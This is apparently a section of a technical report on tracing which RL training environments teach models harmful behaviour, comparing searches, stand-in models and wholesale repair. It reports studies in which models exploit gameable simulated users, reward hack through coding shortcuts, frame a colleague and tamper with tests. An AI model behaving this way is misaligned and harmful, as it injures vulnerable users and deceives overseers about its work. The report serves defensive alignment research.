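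In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three environments, on three seeds each. The models talked to simulated users, half of whom were "gameable", meaning they could reward harmful answers. In Therapy Talk, a life-coach chatbot could encourage a user's existing problem, such as substance abuse. In Action Advice, a general chatbot could encourage someone to take up a harmful habit. In Political QA, it could echo the user's politics. Another model scored how much more harmful the answers to gameable users were than those to other users.

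| Environment | Rank correlation between model size and harmful exploitation |
|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | +0.81 |
| Political QA | +0.72 |

Larger models were less harmful in Therapy Talk but more harmful in the other two environments. A search that uses a small model in place of the large one could flag an environment like Therapy Talk, which barely affects the large model, and miss one like Action Advice, which does affect it.

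Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step to find what caused the reversal. Describing the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation with size. The correlations came close to those in Therapy Talk only after the prompt also explicitly described vulnerable users and the users' writing style no longer revealed who was vulnerable. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle hints.

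Size alone did not protect models in Therapy Talk. Two 7-billion-parameter base models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. A stand-in therefore needs similar earlier training as well as similar abilities. Sampling the models before reinforcement learning would not have revealed which were at risk. In one 4-billion-parameter model, harmful exploitation did not rise during the first half of training, then rose sharply and ended above the level in two smaller models from the same family. These models are much smaller than frontier systems and the users were simulated, so the direction of the effect at larger sizes is unknown.

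Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute also found large differences between models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained four open models in coding environments with three known shortcuts. When the models had learned about the shortcuts only from invented documents, both Olmo models used them and neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt also described the shortcuts, all four models used them. On one test, two seeds of the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague 65% and 39% of the time. The researchers compared these models with controls trained identically except that the shortcuts were disabled. A search could similarly replace a suspect environment with a repaired copy, where one exists, because this changes only the flaw.

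Another way to make a stand-in is to cut down the original model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues did this for mixture-of-experts models in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026). These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The researchers grouped similar experts and kept the most-used one from each group. This cut the compute per training step by a factor of up to 33.3, and the small models reproduced the same kinds of numerical and stability faults as the originals. They did not test learned misbehaviour, and they warn that simply shrinking a model may not preserve the conditions in which reward hacking emerges.

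A stand-in can still help the developer choose where to look first. The developer can run both controls on it and, if it reproduces the behaviour, run the search on it too. The environments that search identifies can then get more weight in the search on the original model. The developer should not use the stand-in to rule out any environment, and should always use the original model for confirmation.

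### Repairing or dropping every suspect

The developer could skip the search and repair all 4,096 environments. In the example, the search and its controls and confirmation cost $2.55 million and avoid 4,093 repairs, so repairing everything costs less if each repair, including the review, costs less than about $620. For the assumed 30-day job on 4,864 chips, the same search costs $89 million, and the break-even point rises to about $22,000 per repair. The cost of a search grows with the size of the model, while the cost of repairs grows with the number of environments, so repairing everything becomes more attractive as models grow. Anthropic's freeze in April 2026 followed roughly this approach.

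Some repairs can be applied to thousands of environments at once, without knowing which ones taught a model to cheat. Microsoft AI noticed models looking up solutions online or in a repository's version history, and tampering with tests. It restricted internet access, removed later changes from the histories and reset modified test files before grading. An AI agent also rewrote unclear task descriptions.

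Dropping suspects is even faster when replacements are plentiful. Microsoft AI started with 4.87 million candidate coding problems and kept the 265,617 that passed its automatic checks. Losing a few hundred suspects would hardly matter to a developer with a surplus like that. If earlier clues have narrowed the list to ten, it makes sense to drop all ten and check the result with ten branches, which use half the compute of a full run.

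Dropping a whole category is more damaging because the model loses the skills those environments taught. The loss may not spread to every other skill, since Microsoft AI found that training on agent tasks neither helped nor harmed performance on single-answer science and mathematics problems. But a large removal could also remove environments that were suppressing the behaviour, as may have happened with Mythos 5.

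Reviewers doing wholesale repair don't know which flaw caused the behaviour, so they can repair thousands of obvious defects and still miss it. Even if the behaviour disappears, the developer won't know which pipeline or supplier to correct, and the next batch of environments may contain the same flaw. If somebody planted the flaw, that person may remain undetected. A search is therefore easier to justify when the developer suspects sabotage, or when the same behaviour keeps returning after repairs.
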